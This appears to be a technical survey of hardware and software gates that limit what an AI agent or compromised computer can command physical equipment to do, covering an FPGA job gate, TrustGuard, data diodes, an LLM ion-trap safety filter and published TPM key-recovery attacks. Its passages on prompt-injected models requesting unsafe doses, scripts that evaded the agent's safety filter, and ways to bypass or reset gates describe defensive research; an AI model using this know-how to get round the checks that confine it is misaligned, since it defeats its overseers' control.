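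To attack the gate, El-Hadedy altered sealed packets in one of six places: the tag, the input address, the weight address, the output address, the sizes or the control options. Ten alterations of each kind at each of the 210 positions gave 12,600 altered jobs. El-Hadedy also made 2,100 attempts to resubmit jobs that had already run. The gate released none of the 14,700, because the tag check stopped every altered job and the sequence check stopped every repeated one. After each rejection, the gate immediately accepted a fresh approved job without a restart.

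El-Hadedy also captured a job, restarted the gate with a new key and submitted the captured job, which the gate rejected. In another test, El-Hadedy submitted 5,880 more bad jobs while a training program was using the accelerator's results to update a model. Neither the program's stored weights nor its logs changed.

Zero successes don't mean that the chance of success is zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the probability p at which n independent failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

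(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For the 12,600 altered jobs, p is about 0.00024, or 1 in 4,200. For the 2,100 repeats, it is about 0.0014, or 1 in 700.

These bounds are of little use for estimating a real attacker's chance of success. A guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds about once in 2^128 attempts, a rate too low for any test to confirm by counting. The attempts also weren't independent, since they repeated the same few alterations, and El-Hadedy describes the bounds as descriptive only. The tests did check whether the circuit around the cipher acts correctly on the cipher's accept or reject result, but they would probably have missed a rare bug. If the gate let through one altered job in a million, 12,600 attempts would fail to reveal it about 99% of the time.

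The verdicts also came from the gate's own status register, because the processor can't read the accelerator's registers. In most of the tests, a faulty gate that wrote to the accelerator and then reported a rejection could have looked the same as a working one.

### What the proof covers

El-Hadedy therefore also proved properties of the gate's Verilog, the source code that describes its circuit. The method is induction, which also proves that a running total stays below its limit. A program checks that a property holds after a reset, and that if it holds at one tick of the clock it still holds at the next, whatever inputs arrive. There are 33 properties, with 72 further checks on individual words in the buffers, and the proof takes about 15 seconds. The most important properties are these:

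- The gate begins writing to the accelerator only after the cipher circuit has reported a valid tag, and only for a number higher than every earlier one.
- The gate has stored the job's number before it begins writing.
- The writes in quarantine cannot change between the approval and the end of the job.
- A locked key cannot change until the next reset.

For the proof, El-Hadedy replaced the cipher circuit with a box that could output anything at any time, so the properties don't depend on how the cipher behaves. They also hold for any addresses and values, and for jobs of up to 32 writes. The proof covers cases the attacks didn't include, such as a bus error partway through a job or a write that arrives while the gate is busy.

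A proof like this can succeed for a bad reason, for instance because the gate never releases anything. El-Hadedy checked for that by planting 12 faults in the source code, one at a time, including a missing sequence comparison and a number stored too late. The proof failed for every fault. A separate search confirmed that the gate could reach all six of its outcomes.

The proof applies only to the source code. It doesn't cover the layout of logic blocks and wires that design tools generate from that code, or the physical chip. It also doesn't cover whether the cipher circuit computes Ascon correctly, which El-Hadedy checked separately against NIST's published test values. And it assumes the circuit is reset only once, at the start. Bhattarai and Vu's theorem assumes a correctly built gate, and this proof establishes part of that assumption for one circuit.

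Other researchers cannot easily repeat the proof, because the design files belong to an ongoing sponsored project and El-Hadedy hasn't published them. The formal properties and the test logs are available only on request. Another team could build a similar gate from the published register map and job format, but would have to prove its own circuit correct.

### Size, speed and a missing measurement

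The gate uses 3,965 (7.45%) of the chip's lookup tables, the small blocks that compute its logic. It needs none of the chip's memory blocks, which the accelerator had already filled.

An unprotected job takes about 3 microseconds to start, and a sealed one takes about 13. Copying the packet into the gate takes 9.4 of those microseconds, and the gate takes the other 3.6 to check the packet and write the registers. The accelerator then runs for roughly 0.7 or 2.1 milliseconds, depending on the job, so the gate lengthens the job by between 0.5% and 1.4%. Larger matrices don't increase the delay because their data doesn't pass through the gate.

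The gate's own check is about 90,000 times as fast as the TPM signature that Sambrook and Sovio measured, so it would be fast enough for controlling a motor. It is faster partly because the gate shares a secret key with the authority instead of verifying a public-key signature. But anyone who extracts that key from the gate can approve jobs, which they could not do with a public key.

El-Hadedy didn't measure how long the authority takes to seal a job and send it over the network. If it took 1 millisecond per job, 210 jobs would add about a fifth of a second to each run of the model, roughly as long as the accelerator spends computing. The authority could avoid much of this delay by sending jobs ahead of time if the sequence of multiplications is fixed, but not if an agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one.

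### How other gates divide the work

Some hardware gates check only where a write is going. *AKER* (Restuccia, Meza and Kastner, 2021) describes a wrapper for any component that can send requests across a chip. A separate trusted component gives the wrapper a list of address ranges for reading and another for writing, and the wrapper blocks every request outside them. It compares a request with all the ranges at once, so the check takes a single clock cycle. After one illegal request, it blocks all requests from the offending component until the trusted component readmits it. On the pump, such a wrapper could let the processor set the volume but never the syringe diameter. It would still pass a volume of 500 mL, because it checks the address and not the value.

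Cloud customers worry instead that the company renting out the FPGA could read or alter their data. *ShEF* (2021) describes a shield of FPGA logic that decrypts and authenticates each register write, then stores it in the accelerator's register. The shield also protects the accelerator's memory traffic. According to El-Hadedy, *Salus* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2024) does the same for register writes and adds a counter. Both systems pass on each write as they verify it, so neither holds back a whole job.

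*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) puts the check inside a graphics processor. As El-Hadedy describes it, the processor verifies a whole group of commands before running them and uses a counter to detect repeats. This meets all three conditions but requires the manufacturer to modify the processor. Volos and colleagues emulated the new hardware features on ordinary Nvidia chips.

El-Hadedy compares the designs using the costs that each team reported:

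| Design | What it checks | Holds back the whole job? | Rejects repeats? | Lookup tables | Reported slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AKER | The address of each access | No | No | 326 to 730 per wrapper | One clock cycle per access |
| ShEF | The tag on each register write | No | No counter described for registers | 12,423 | Almost none if it protects only registers |
| Salus | The tag and counter on each register write | No | Yes | 27,667 | Up to 5% on the FPGA |
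| Graviton | Groups of commands | Yes | Yes | Not reported | 17% to 33% |
| WADJET | The complete job | Yes | Yes | 3,965 | About 10 microseconds per job |

The larger designs in the table do more, so the table is not a ranking. ShEF and Graviton encrypt the data that an accelerator works on, while El-Hadedy's gate leaves data unprotected. This encryption accounts for most of Graviton's slowdown. A system could combine encryption of the data with a gate that decides which jobs may start. El-Hadedy's gate is about a third of the size of ShEF's register protection, partly because it uses Ascon, a compact cipher.

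### Approved arithmetic, unapproved words

Suppose the laboratory runs its own language model on the protected accelerator, and a planted sentence leads the model to write "dispense 50 mL" instead of "dispense 5 mL". Each step in producing either text uses the same kinds of matrix multiplication, with the same sizes and addresses. The authority still approves the jobs, and the gate still releases them. The two requests differ only in the numbers stored in memory, which the gate never examines.

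An attacker who controls the operating system can use the same gap to change the model's inputs in memory before a job starts, or its results afterwards, without altering the job itself. The gate prevents narrower faults, such as a compromised driver making the accelerator overwrite another program's memory or repeat a finished job. To restrict what the model does, the laboratory would have to put the gate between the model's instructions and the device that carries them out.

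### Moving the gate to the pump

El-Hadedy's gate doesn't interpret the registers it writes, so it could control any device whose jobs are lists of register writes that end with a start signal. The pump would have to connect to the FPGA rather than the processor. In *BYOTEE*, a system for running protected programs on FPGAs, Armanuzzaman and Zhao (2022) treat such direct connections as standard on commercial chips of this type.

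A pump job might set the syringe diameter, the volume and the speed, then start the motor. Because the authority seals all four writes together, software could no longer set a wrong diameter before an approved dose. The authority could also keep the running total for the flask. Each sealed dose runs at most once, so the pump can never receive commands for more than the authority has counted. If hostile software withholds a dose, the total will be too high, which is safer than too low.

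The authority's task becomes much harder. In El-Hadedy's tests, the authority filled in fixed addresses and known sizes, so it never had to judge a request. For the pump, it would receive a new request for each dose and would need a volume limit, a running total or a person to decide whether to approve it. To catch the authority's mistakes, the laboratory could add a circuit to the gate that compares each dose with 10 mL, but it would then have to extend the proof to cover that circuit.

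Delay also becomes a problem when the gate controls a pump. Suppose the authority seals a 5 mL dose at ten o'clock, and hostile software holds the packet until eleven, when a different flask is under the pump. If no later job has gone through, the dose still has the highest number and the gate releases it. A pump gate would therefore need an expiry time, measured by a timer that the processor's software cannot reset or slow down. El-Hadedy did not need one because a late matrix multiplication wastes only time.

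The gate also accepts a new job as soon as the device has acknowledged the last write of the current one, even if the device is still working. In the tests, the software waited for the accelerator to finish before sending the next job. Hostile software wouldn't wait, and a second approved dose could change the speed or volume while the piston was still moving. El-Hadedy leaves to future work a gate that waits until the device is idle.

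Many pumps take text commands over a serial cable instead of register writes. For those pumps, the gate would need a different circuit to send the commands, and El-Hadedy's proof wouldn't cover that circuit.

### Keeping the gate in place

All of this assumes that untrusted software can't control the reset, clock or configuration, as El-Hadedy requires. On the Zynq-7020, software on the processor ordinarily controls all three, and the prototype doesn't restrict it. A hostile operating system could therefore have removed the gate from the test board, but none of the 14,700 attacks included this.

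The secret key doesn't help here, because a configuration that bypasses the gate never has to open a sealed job.

In *T-Edge*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) restrict these controls with TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that divides the machine into a secure world and a normal one. The ordinary operating system runs in the normal world and cannot use the secure world's memory or devices. In their design, only a trusted program in the secure world can load a new FPGA configuration. If nobody needs to load new configurations, the current one can disable reloading until the next full restart. They also recommend disabling the chip's debugging port in production.

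Switching off reloading suits a pump gate because its circuit should rarely change, but the laboratory also has to control what loads at a restart. Shen and colleagues verify a signature only on the first piece of start-up code, so that outside developers can supply their own software. This first piece then hashes everything else and reports the hashes, but it doesn't block anything. A remote customer who sees the wrong hash can withhold their data, but a pump can't act on the report. Its gate therefore needs start-up code that refuses any configuration without a valid signature.

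Relying on the secure world also means trusting a lot of code. Shen and colleagues run OP-TEE, an operating system for the secure world, which Armanuzzaman and Zhao put at 277,000 lines of code. Anderson's panel judged systems in that size range far too big to analyse. Armanuzzaman and Zhao assume that an attacker may take over the secure world too. An attacker who did so could reset or replace El-Hadedy's gate. *ShEF* reduces this risk by using a dedicated processor with its own private memory to load the accelerator's configuration and then watch the configuration and debugging ports.

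### Measuring a configuration with a TPM

A TPM can record which configuration an FPGA has loaded, in the same way that it records software. Mao and Chang (2025), in *TPM2.0-Supported Runtime Customizable TEE on FPGA-SoC with User-Controllable vTPM*, built a system that does this on a larger Zynq chip. It divides the record among the TPM's registers:

| Register | What it records |
| --- | --- |
| PCR 0 to 7 | The start-up code, firmware and operating systems |
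| PCR 8 | Each circuit that the user loads into the FPGA |
| PCR 9 | The inputs to each use of that circuit |
| PCR 10 | The outputs |

To load a circuit, the user sends a command that Mao and Chang added to the TPM's standard set. A trusted program in the secure world decrypts the configuration file, loads it and returns its hash. The TPM then extends PCR 8 with that hash. The ordinary operating system can't load a circuit itself, because Mao and Chang removed its access to the configuration port.

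The same toy rule as before (multiply the old value by 7, add the measurement and keep the last two digits) shows how PCR 8 would reveal a replaced configuration. Suppose the gate's configuration measures 38 and an attacker's bypass measures 55. After the gate loads, the register holds 38. If someone then loads the bypass, the register changes to 21, because 7 × 38 + 55 = 321. If they reload the gate to hide what they did, it changes to 85, because 7 × 21 + 38 = 185. The register doesn't return to 38, so the laboratory can detect a temporary replacement as well as a permanent one.

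The authority could use this record when it sets up the gate, by asking for a quote and supplying the secret key only if PCR 8 matches the approved configuration. For the pump, this works only if the configuration port is also closed. PCR 8 records only circuits that arrive by the proper route, so it would not show one that an attacker loaded another way, and a bypass doesn't need the key.

Mao and Chang's TPM is a program rather than a chip. It runs on the user's own computer and connects to the FPGA over an encrypted link. They chose this design because they don't think a cloud customer can trust a TPM chip that belongs to the cloud company. In the laboratory, the program could run on the authority's computer. An attacker who took over the pump's computer could not rewrite the record on the authority's computer, but the record would be only as safe as that computer. Mao and Chang's threat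 model excludes physical attacks.

Extending a register took 82 milliseconds over the encrypted link and 39 without encryption. The encrypted delay is negligible when a circuit loads once a day, and acceptable for recording each dose. It would be far too long for the 210 jobs in one run of El-Hadedy's language model, where two extensions per job would add about 34 seconds.

A matching hash shows that the chip loaded the expected file, not that the file contains a correct gate. To check the gate itself, someone has to review the source code, generate the configuration from it, and compare the hashes. The laboratory could do this with a published design, but with El-Hadedy's it would have to rely on the hash El-Hadedy supplied.

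## Devices that check everything leaving an untrusted computer

El-Hadedy's gate controls which jobs may start, but it doesn't check whether the computer's results are right. *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes TrustGuard, a design that treats the whole computer as untrusted, including its processor, and checks everything that comes out. A small separate chip, the Sentry, sits on the only path between the computer and everything outside it. The Sentry releases a result only if it came from a signed program that the processor executed correctly.

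They distrust the processor because a fault in it can defeat even perfect software. One attack they cite works if the processor multiplies just one pair of 64-bit numbers wrongly. An attacker who knows the pair can break any key used on that processor by RSA, a common signature and encryption method.

### How the Sentry checks a processor

A second full processor could repeat all the work, but it would be expensive and might have the same hidden fault. The Sentry can be much simpler because the main processor does the difficult parts, such as predicting which way a program will branch and choosing an efficient order for its instructions. The main processor then reports the result of every instruction to the Sentry. Ghosh (2017), in *TrustGuard*, the dissertation behind the design, describes four steps for each instruction:

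1. The Sentry reads the next instruction from its own verified copy of the program, so the processor cannot slip in an extra one.
2. It collects the numbers that the instruction works on.
3. It does the calculation itself.
4. It compares its answer with the processor's. If they differ, the Sentry alerts the user and blocks all output that depends on the wrong answer.

The Sentry runs at half the processor's speed, so it has to check several instructions at once. Suppose the pump's program converts 5 mL into motor steps by multiplying by 100, adding 20 and doubling the result. The processor has to do these in order, because each calculation needs the previous answer. The Sentry already has all three reported answers, so it can check all three together:

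| Instruction | Correct processor reports | Sentry's check | Faulty processor reports | Sentry's check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 100 | 500 | Right | 5,000 | Wrong |
| Add 20 | 520 | Right | 5,020 | Right, given 5,000 |
| Double it | 1,040 | Right | 10,040 | Right, given 5,020 |

The last two checks pass for the faulty processor because the Sentry used the false 5,000 as an input. But the first check fails, and one failure is enough to block the output. If every check passes, the first answer is right, so the second is too, and so on. In Ghosh's example of ten instructions, checking them one at a time takes 40 clock cycles. Checking up to four at once takes 8 cycles if the Sentry waits for each answer that a later instruction needs, and 6 if it uses the reported answers.

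Memory is harder to check because the Sentry is too small to keep a copy of it. Whenever changed data leaves the Sentry's small cache, the Sentry computes an authentication code over the data and a counter, then stores all three in ordinary memory. If the memory later returns altered data, the code won't match. Faulty memory could also return an old dose with its old counter and code, which is a replay attack inside the machine. To detect this, the Sentry arranges the counters in a tree, where each level authenticates the one below, and keeps the top value itself, so an old counter won't match the current top value. Output waits in a buffer until these checks finish.

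### What the checking costs

Zhang and colleagues simulated a 2 GHz processor with a Sentry and ran 15 test programs on it. In the main configuration, the Sentry ran at 1 GHz and checked up to eight instructions at once over a link that carried 16 gigabytes per second.

| Configuration | Average slowdown |
| --- | --- |
| Main configuration | 15.2% |
| Sentry checks only two instructions at once | 41.6% |
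| Sentry runs at 500 MHz | 18.3% |
| Link carries 8 gigabytes per second | 27.9% |
| Link carries 32 gigabytes per second | 14.2% |

The paper's summary gives the slowdown as less than 15%, which matches only the result for the fastest link. Ghosh's earlier simulations gave 8.5%. In the main configuration, the Sentry finished checking an instruction an average of 56 billionths of a second after the processor completed it, a delay that would not matter to a pump. Energy use rose by 41%, and the Sentry itself accounted for about half of the increase.

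Zhang and colleagues also built a Sentry on an FPGA. Its source code has 3,543 lines, nearly half of them for arithmetic on fractions. A simple open-source processor in their comparison has 7,270 lines, and three faster ones have between 15,450 and 22,827. Line counts are a rough measure, especially across different languages, but the Sentry clearly has less code to inspect. The researchers argue that people could formally verify a chip this simple and have it made in a factory they trust, separately from the processor.

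Formal verification of a small unit inside an untrusted machine is realistic. *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (Tan, Fisseha and colleagues, 2023) proved that a unit which decrypts numbers, calculates with them and encrypts the answer does not reveal the numbers to any program, even through its timing. The same method found the leaks in four deliberately flawed versions. But this unit protects secrets and does not check output, so hostile software could still make it run the wrong calculation.

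A laboratory couldn't add a Sentry to a computer it already owns, because the main processor needs extra circuits to report its work. The prototype design also covers only a single-core processor. It doesn't guarantee availability, and it assumes nobody can reach the Sentry or wire a path around it.

### A harmful instruction, correctly computed

TrustGuard protects against tampering by the computer that runs a model, but not against bad instructions from the model itself. Suppose the laboratory runs a signed agent program and a signed copy of the language model on a TrustGuard machine, and a planted sentence leads the model to ask for 50 mL. The Sentry repeats the arithmetic, finds no error and releases the instruction, because the processor did what the signed software told it to do. If the model asks for 5 mL and unsigned malware or a hidden circuit then changes the amount to 50 mL, the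 Sentry blocks the output.

It also doesn't fully defend against the signed software. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about flaws in signed programs, and Ghosh assumes that the operating system is signed and not malicious. If an attacker uses a flaw in the agent program to change a stored dose without running their own code, the Sentry may have nothing to detect.

The laboratory could still benefit from putting its 10 mL limit in the signed program, because the Sentry would then ensure that the processor had applied the limit to each dose. Without a Sentry, a faulty processor could skip the check.

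### Re-checking a neural network

Repeating all of a language model's arithmetic would be very slow on this design. A model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) does roughly 14 billion multiplications and additions for each token. At 1 GHz and eight instructions per cycle, the Sentry could check at most 8 billion instructions per second, so one token would take almost two seconds. Sending the parameters to the Sentry, 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, would take almost another second over the 16-gigabyte-per-second link.

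Larger hardware doesn't solve this easily. Models normally run on chips with thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel. Zhang and colleagues considered one Sentry for each core of an ordinary multicore processor and concluded that the links would need infeasible bandwidth. The Sentries would probably have to be on the same piece of silicon as the processor, so the laboratory would have to trust the factory that made both.

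Mathematics offers a shortcut for the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work. To check a claim that A × B = C, the checker picks a column r of random numbers and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion for recomputing C by the usual method. If the checker chooses each entry of r from a million whole numbers, a wrong C has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing. But a model that writes for a single user usually multiplies each matrix by one column at a time, which takes about as little computation as the check. Accelerators also round their results, so the checker would have to tolerate small differences, and an attacker might hide changes within that tolerance.

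Zhang and colleagues propose reducing how much the Sentry re-checks. When an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm, the Sentry would check only the small program that confirms it. For example, one program may search for a long time for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, and a much smaller program can then confirm that the values work. A language model that chooses a 5 mL dose gives no comparable evidence that the dose is right, but a small program can confirm that it is under 10 mL. The feasible design therefore has the Sentry verify the program that applies the policy and leaves the neural network unchecked. The Guillotine proposal (2025), based on a similar distrust, would confine a potentially dangerous AI model on specially designed hardware that controls its contact with the outside world.

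### One-way links

Governments have long connected secret networks to less trusted ones, and they buy hardware that checks what passes between them. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes guidance on these "cross-domain" connections. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* reports that an earlier version of the guidance set out 13 principles, each describing protection against one type of attack. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (NCSC, 2026) warns against thinking of the connection as one appliance that removes all risk. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the NCSC now describes a series of functions that build confidence in data as it moves.

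One common component is the data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. It can use a light source at one end and a detector at the other, so nothing can physically be sent back. Gedrojc (2010) specified the security claims for an optical data diode from the Dutch company Fox-IT at the highest assurance level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. The claim that data flows only one way suits a high level of assurance because it doesn't depend on what the data means.

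For the same reason, a diode between the agent's computer and the pump would carry "dispense 50 mL" as readily as "dispense 5 mL". It would also stop the agent from getting readings back, unless the laboratory added a second diode. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a brochure from a maker of such equipment, recommends separate paths for import and export. Everfox combines the one-way import path with a protocol break, which ends the sender's connection and starts a new one on the other side. The break keeps attacks hidden in the connection's control data from reaching the receiver, but the content still needs checking.

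### Why a simple format can be checked in logic

If the pump's checker accepts only four-digit messages that give the dose in tenths of a millilitre, the message for 5 mL is 0050. A circuit has to confirm that the message has four characters, that each is a digit, and that the number is between 1 and 100. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, so an engineer testing 100 million a second could test them all in about 43 seconds. Anderson's requirement that people can test a reference monitor completely is realistic for a checker like this.

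More flexible formats are harder to check. XML and JSON, two common formats for structured data, let items contain other items, which can contain more in turn. To match each closing mark with its opening mark, a checker has to keep track of every item that is still open. *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays* presents a system that uses a formal grammar for JSON to automatically generate an FPGA circuit with this kind of memory. The circuit's memory is finite, so it has to limit how deeply items can nest.

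A message can be correctly formed and still be unacceptable. Becrypt (2026), which sells a cross-domain product, uses a hardware module to check that messages are well-formed XML, to protect the software that reads them. A second stage then checks whether the content makes sense for the receiving application. A message specifying a 500 mL dose would pass the first stage, and the second would catch it only if someone had written a rule about volumes.

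Rules that connect several values are easy to miss. Bratus's *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, a document from the US defence research agency DARPA, recommends listing every such rule in a formal model and generating the checking code from it. For the pump, one such rule links syringe diameter to volume.

Documents and images are too complicated to check this way directly. The NCSC's pattern for importing data therefore has software convert a complex file into a simple format and a separate component verify the result. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection*, a vendor's account, describes doing the conversion in software and the verification in an FPGA. A hostile file may take over the converter, but the converter can still send only what the checker permits, which limits the damage. It could still change 5 mL to 8 mL, because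 both are valid in form and the checker doesn't verify that the output is faithful to the original.

This method suits an AI agent's output when its actions fit a short list, like the typed actions in Bhattarai and Vu's design. It doesn't suit free text, because an instruction like "give it the same as yesterday, twice" contains no number to compare with a limit. Any software that interprets the sentence has to make the judgement that the checker was meant to verify. Program code has a strict grammar, but a grammatically correct program can do almost anything, and its effects may depend on data it reads later. Converting code to a fixed list of harmless operations would remove the flexibility that made it useful.

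The FPGA in such a product also needs protection from reconfiguration, which El-Hadedy's test board lacked. Owl Cyber Defense's *Hardware-Based Filtering* describes a design in which only a separate administrative processor, with no connection to the data path, can load a new configuration. The FPGA also accepts only signed configurations, and the signing key is not stored on that processor, so an attacker who took over the processor still could not load their own circuit.

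### A machine made of separate computers

A Sentry checks a complicated processor from outside, whereas Yao and colleagues keep sensitive programs off that processor. Their smartphone design has separate processors for ordinary apps, for sensitive programs, for each input or output device, and for a resource manager that controls access to resources. These units, called domains, share no memory and exchange messages only through hardware mailboxes.

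One end of a mailbox is permanently wired to a domain, such as the one that runs the insulin pump. The resource manager can assign the other end to one program at a time, for a limited period and, if needed, a limited number of messages. The program can read the mailbox's status to confirm that it has exclusive use and to check how much of its allowance remains. Another small circuit, the reset guard, prevents the resource manager from restarting either domain before the allowance runs out.

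Exclusive use isn't enough if the previous user left the device's software in a bad state. The TPM helps by keeping a separate PCR for each device's domain. The device's software extends that PCR when the first message arrives, before processing it. A quote therefore shows a program which software the device loaded and whether anyone has used the device since its last reset. An ordinary TPM describes only the machine as a whole, and Yao and colleagues note that their design needs TPM settings that existing chips don't have. They emulated the TPM on a small separate computer.

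The prototype runs Linux on the board's main processor and has seven simple processors built in the FPGA: two for sensitive programs, one for the resource manager and four for devices. The circuits that have to withstand hostile input, including the mailbox and the reset guard, are formally verified. The mailbox proofs show that a domain without exclusive access cannot read or write messages, and that a domain with access keeps it until its allowance runs out or it gives up access.

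The additional hardware needs about 166 million transistors, nearly all for memory. Some phone chips have 15 billion, so this would add around 1% to 2%. Ordinary programs lost almost no speed, with one test taking 3.86 seconds instead of 3.84. A sensitive program that read a file, hashed it and sent the hash over the network took 2.37 seconds, compared with 0.23 seconds for a similar program on an ordinary machine. The FPGA's slow clock explains part of this difference, and a manufactured chip should be faster. While a sensitive program used storage, the rest of the phone had to wait about 2.6 seconds for access.

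In the laboratory, the agent could run on the main processor and send requests to a small program that has exclusive use of the pump and holds the volume limit and the running total. An attacker who took over Linux could then send that program any request but couldn't reach the pump directly or rewrite the limit. The program would still have to withstand hostile requests, and Yao and colleagues accept that no arrangement of hardware removes this requirement.

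The design also gives weaker protection against missed doses than against tampering. The insulin program has to run at fixed intervals and keep its readings between runs, so it depends on the resource manager to start it and on the storage domain to preserve its data. An attacker who controlled either one couldn't alter a dose in progress but could prevent the next one.

### A language model in an ion-trap laboratory

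A physics experiment at Duke University shows how such checks work when an AI agent controls real equipment. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) let an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 run an ion trap, which holds charged atoms in electric fields while lasers cool and control them. The agent wrote its own control programs. It built five stages of calibration, four of them without advice, and cancelled magnetic noise from the power line with repeated help from the operators.

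A wrong voltage or radio-frequency power could damage the trap, so every tool call first goes to a program called the safety filter. For a control script, the filter works as follows:

1. It searches the script for forbidden constructs, such as commands that would reach the host computer.
2. It runs the script against simulated equipment on another machine and lists every operation the script would perform.
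3. It compares each frequency, amplitude, voltage and similar setting with the operator's limits for that device. A value over the limit blocks the script, and a device with no limits on file sends it to a person.
4. If everything passes, the filter issues a token that authorizes only that exact call, once.

The filter rejects any script that operates the oxygen supply, and the agent has no connection to the oven that produces the atoms.

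The simulation converts free-form program code into a list of simple operations, which can be checked much like a converted document. The method has trouble with programs whose next step depends on a measurement. The simulated light detector always reports zero, so the filter examines only one of the possible paths. Ten yes-or-no measurements could produce 1,024 paths, and a loop that waits for a certain reading may have no fixed number of paths. The filter therefore tries to reject such scripts, and in the pump laboratory it would have to reject "add acid until the solution turns pink".

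Wang and colleagues tested the filter on a second ion-trap system at the University of Maryland, with live control hardware but no ions in use. They ran 1,932 scripts, some legitimate and some designed to get past the filter, and about 250 further tests of its internal parts. The filter approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts. It rejected every script with an undisguised request for a value over a configured limit, including values that built up through loops. All attempts to reuse a token or transfer it to another call failed.

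Some of the evasive scripts got through. The researchers say this is partly because the design deliberately leaves some tasks to the operator, such as declaring every device and setting the right limits. They also acknowledge three remaining gaps: searching code for forbidden constructs can't catch every disguised construct, the simulator doesn't reproduce every feature of the equipment, and one way of running files bypasses the review. They plan to replace the list of forbidden constructs with a list of permitted ones, which would block unfamiliar code by default.

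The 631 approvals easily meet Bhattarai and Vu's target of blocking fewer than 5% of legitimate actions. But the test scripts came from the researchers and a language model, not from months of ordinary work, and covered the routine calibrations that the filter was designed for. The filter also checks each script separately, so a similar filter on the pump would need to keep a running total across scripts.

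All of these checks are software. The filter runs under its own restricted account, and the agent can reach the equipment only through the filter. This is good protection against an agent that makes mistakes or is misled by hostile text, which is the threat Wang and colleagues designed it for. They did not design it to stop an attacker who controls the operating system, who could alter the limits or send commands directly to the control system.

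A hardware gate could close part of this gap. At present, the filter checks a simulated list of operations and then the equipment runs the original script, so the check misses any difference between simulator and equipment. Instead, the filter could act as the authority and seal the approved list, and a circuit like El-Hadedy's could send the devices only the operations on it. Differences between simulator and equipment would then no longer affect which commands reached the devices. The laboratory would have to give up programs that react to measurements, though the filter already tries to exclude most of these. Someone would also have to build a gate fast enough for operations timed in billionths of a second.

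## How the hardware itself has been broken

A circuit that sends the equipment only approved operations protects the laboratory as long as nobody copies its keys or replaces its configuration. Researchers have done both to commercial security hardware. Some attacks used only software, while others required opening the machine and attaching wires. The difference matters for AI because a program that has taken over a computer could carry out a software attack but can't attach wires to the motherboard.

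*SoK* (Schneider, Masti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of trusted execution environments (TEEs), classifies attackers by their access. Some can only run an ordinary program, some control the operating system or the start-up code, and others can tap the wires between chips or tamper with a chip itself. The survey found no TEE design that defends against tampering with the chip.

### Private keys recovered by software

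One attack on TPMs required no access to the TPM. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) recounts that TPMs made by Infineon generated the secret prime numbers behind RSA keys with a recognisable structure, which other researchers used to compute private keys from public ones. If the pump-signing key had this weakness, anyone who read the public key stored in the pump could sign an order for a dose of any size. A firmware update can't fix a key that already exists, so the owner has to create a new one and set the pump to accept it.

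Moghimi and colleagues found a different leak, in how long TPMs take to sign. ECDSA, a common signature method, produces two numbers, r and s, for a message m:

s = k⁻¹(H(m) + d·r) mod n

Here d is the private key, H(m) is the hash of the message and n is a fixed public number. The TPM chooses a new secret random number k for every signature and calculates r from it. Anyone who learned k for a single signature could solve the equation for d.

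The vulnerable TPMs finished signing sooner when the nonce k began with a run of zeros, so the signing time revealed roughly how small k was. A few dozen such hints are enough to find the private key, because only one key fits them all. On Intel's TPM, about one signature in 16 gave a useful hint, and 78 useful signatures revealed the key 92% of the time, so an attacker needed about 1,248 signatures (16 × 78).

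| Attacker's access | TPM | Signatures needed | Time to collect them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Administrator on the computer | Intel, firmware | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Administrator on the computer | STMicroelectronics, separate chip | 39,980 | 80 minutes |
| Ordinary user on the computer | Intel, firmware | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Another computer on the local network | Intel, firmware | 44,032 | About 5 hours |

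The network attack targeted a server that uses its TPM to prove its identity to people logging in remotely. The researchers' computer reached the server through a single switch. A busier or more distant connection would add noise to the timings.

Intel's firmware TPM was in computers from Lenovo, Dell, HP and others, and Intel released a patch in November 2019. STMicroelectronics supplied a revised product, which Moghimi and colleagues tested and found resistant to the attack. The original STMicroelectronics chip had passed a Common Criteria evaluation that was supposed to cover timing attacks. Moghimi and colleagues note that this was the second time such an evaluation had missed a serious flaw in a TPM. The first was the flaw in Infineon's keys. They also tested a newer Infineon chip, whose ECDSA timings varied but showed no pattern they could exploit, and a Nuvoton chip, whose ECDSA timings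 were constant.

This attack removes the main benefit of keeping the pump-signing key in a TPM, which is that an attacker who takes over the computer can't copy the key.

Requiring the authority's approval for every signature would only slow the attack, because an attacker who controls the operating system can time the approved signatures. A laboratory that signed twenty doses a day on an unpatched Intel TPM would produce 1,248 signatures in about two months, enough for the attacker to recover the key. The attacker could then sign doses without the authority's approval, because the pump checks only for the TPM key's signature.

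### False measurements and hostile commands

TPMs have also been broken without timing measurements. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier discovery that a malformed command could take control of the program that implements AMD's firmware TPM, which could defeat any of the TPM's guarantees. AMD fixed the bug with a firmware update.

The other flaw concerned power management. Han and colleagues found two ways to reset a TPM's PCRs and then forge their values. One exploited an unclear part of the TPM 2.0 specification, and the other exploited a bug in tboot, a program that measures software as Intel machines start. The researchers supplied a patch for tboot and reported the specification problem to Intel and several computer makers. Jacob and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the problem still affected BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption, and that Microsoft advised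 users to disable standby.

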